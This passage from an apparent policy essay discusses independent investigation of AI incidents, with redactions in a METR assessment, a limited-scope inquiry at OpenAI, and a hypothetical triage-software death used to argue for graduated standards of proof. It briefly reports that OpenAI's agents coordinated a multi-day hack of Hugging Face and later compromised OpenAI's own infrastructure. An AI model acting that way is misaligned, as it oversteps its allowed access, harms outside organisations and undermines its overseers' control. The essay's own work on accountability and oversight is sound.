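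A "narrow" redaction right can still remove much of the evidence behind a report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check how METR interpreted it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

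That may be acceptable in a general assessment of risk. An evaluator could also warn hospitals about a hazard while keeping the proof confidential. But no board should discipline the nurse based on evidence that she and her expert are not allowed to see.

The first test of such access after a major incident came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. According to METR's report, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and OpenAI's internal investigation. They also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away.

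OpenAI redacted little that mattered to the investigators' conclusions, so the agreed scope was a more serious limit than the redactions. Investigators can describe what agents did in one week without seeing the rest of the record, but they cannot rule out a cause outside the period or the systems they are allowed to examine.

Evaluators at a model developer would also have only part of the evidence on the man's death. They might find the exact model version and help engineers rerun his case, but the hospital's server held the lost log entries, and the vendor wrote the code that connected the model to patient records. A statutory investigator would need access to all three organisations. The evaluators could still assist the investigator. Britain's Act similarly allows for regulations that let inspectors appoint outside experts and share their powers with them.

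### One standard or several

Suppose an independent investigator with that access examines the man's death and estimates that:

- there is a 40% chance that the software's treatment of the blank field contributed to it;
- there is a 75% chance that the nurse skipped the second blood pressure reading;
- there is a 45% chance that she saw a warning about the missing reading and recklessly ignored it.

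With these estimates, no single threshold would get the software fixed without also producing a finding that the nurse was reckless. If every finding has to pass 50%, investigators will report that she skipped the reading and treat the software as though it played no part, and other hospitals will keep using it. At 90%, they would make no adverse finding against her, but the software would also stay unchanged. At 30%, the vendor would have to fix the blank-field problem, but investigators would also call her reckless, a finding more likely to be wrong than right.

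A graduated scheme would set a separate threshold for each consequence. The version in the table, which none of the proposals above contains, combines the ATSB's two-in-three threshold for contributing factors with the principle that the threshold should depend on how harmful an error would be. The percentages are illustrative.

| Decision | Who makes it | How sure they must be | Result in the triage case |
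|---|---|---|---|
| Warn other hospitals or change the software | Safety investigator, regulator or vendor | Credible evidence of a serious hazard, perhaps 10% | The vendor adds a check for blank fields |
| State that a person made an error | Safety investigator | Probable, more than about 66% | The report says she probably skipped the reading, and examines why |
| Blame or discipline a person | Disciplinary board | Highly probable, perhaps 90% | The board does not find her reckless |

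The investigator would also need to put the chance that the software had contributed above 66% to state that it had, and below about 10% to state that it had not. At 40%, the finding would be "undetermined". English coroners can already record an open conclusion, and American fire investigators can classify a fire's cause as undetermined. The label would matter to the nurse because the hospital could not then describe the software as cleared.

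Before blaming her, the board would have to rule out only the system faults that could excuse her, such as a misleading screen. A mistake in the ranking would not excuse her if she saw a clear warning and knowingly ignored a serious danger.

This scheme does not fully cover compensation, because the result also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the chance is 40%, the family would lose an ordinary claim against the vendor, but a presumption under the Product Liability Directive could change that. A criminal court would still require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

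The bodies could share some evidence even if they use different standards of proof. Logs and test results should go to the board, the family and the nurse, who may need them to defend herself. Her interview with the safety investigator should stay confidential, because otherwise nurses involved in later incidents will not talk to investigators. A complete firewall like the one planned for British vehicle inspectors would protect her interview, but it could also prevent the people deciding her case from seeing technical evidence that supports her.

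### Complexity, "undetermined" and delay

One argument for a single standard is that people can understand it. English civil courts apply the balance of probabilities to claims of very different gravity. Under a graduated scheme, investigations of the same death could issue a safety warning, find that human error was probable, assign no blame and leave software fault undetermined. A newspaper might reduce these findings to "nurse skipped check". Investigators can reduce the confusion by publishing one set of estimates for each body to compare with its own threshold. They can also leave out the nurse's name, though they cannot stop her colleagues from working out who she is.

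An "undetermined" finding is also open to abuse. It would suit a vendor that expects to lose on the evidence, or an investigator who wants to avoid a fight with a powerful company or ministry, and the wide range between 10% and 66% would make it common. Each report that reaches this finding should therefore list the explanations that remain open, identify which records are missing and who should have kept them, and specify what new evidence would reopen the case. If the report named the vendor as responsible for the missing records, a court could hold their absence against the vendor, which would then have less reason to hope for an undetermined finding.

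Separate inquiries can also take years, especially if each waits for the previous one. The nurse might be suspended the whole time, and the family might go without compensation. Under aviation's Annex 13, governments should publish a final report within 12 months if possible, and an interim statement on each anniversary if not. Even so, the Air India 171 report was apparently still outstanding after almost 18 months. The low threshold for safety action removes the most dangerous delay, because the vendor can fix the blank-field problem before anyone decides whom to blame.

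Evidence can also disappear during the wait. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period could run out while a disciplinary board waits for a safety report. The first investigator to arrive should therefore be able to order everyone who holds evidence to leave it untouched, as Britain's Act allows its vehicle inspectors to do.
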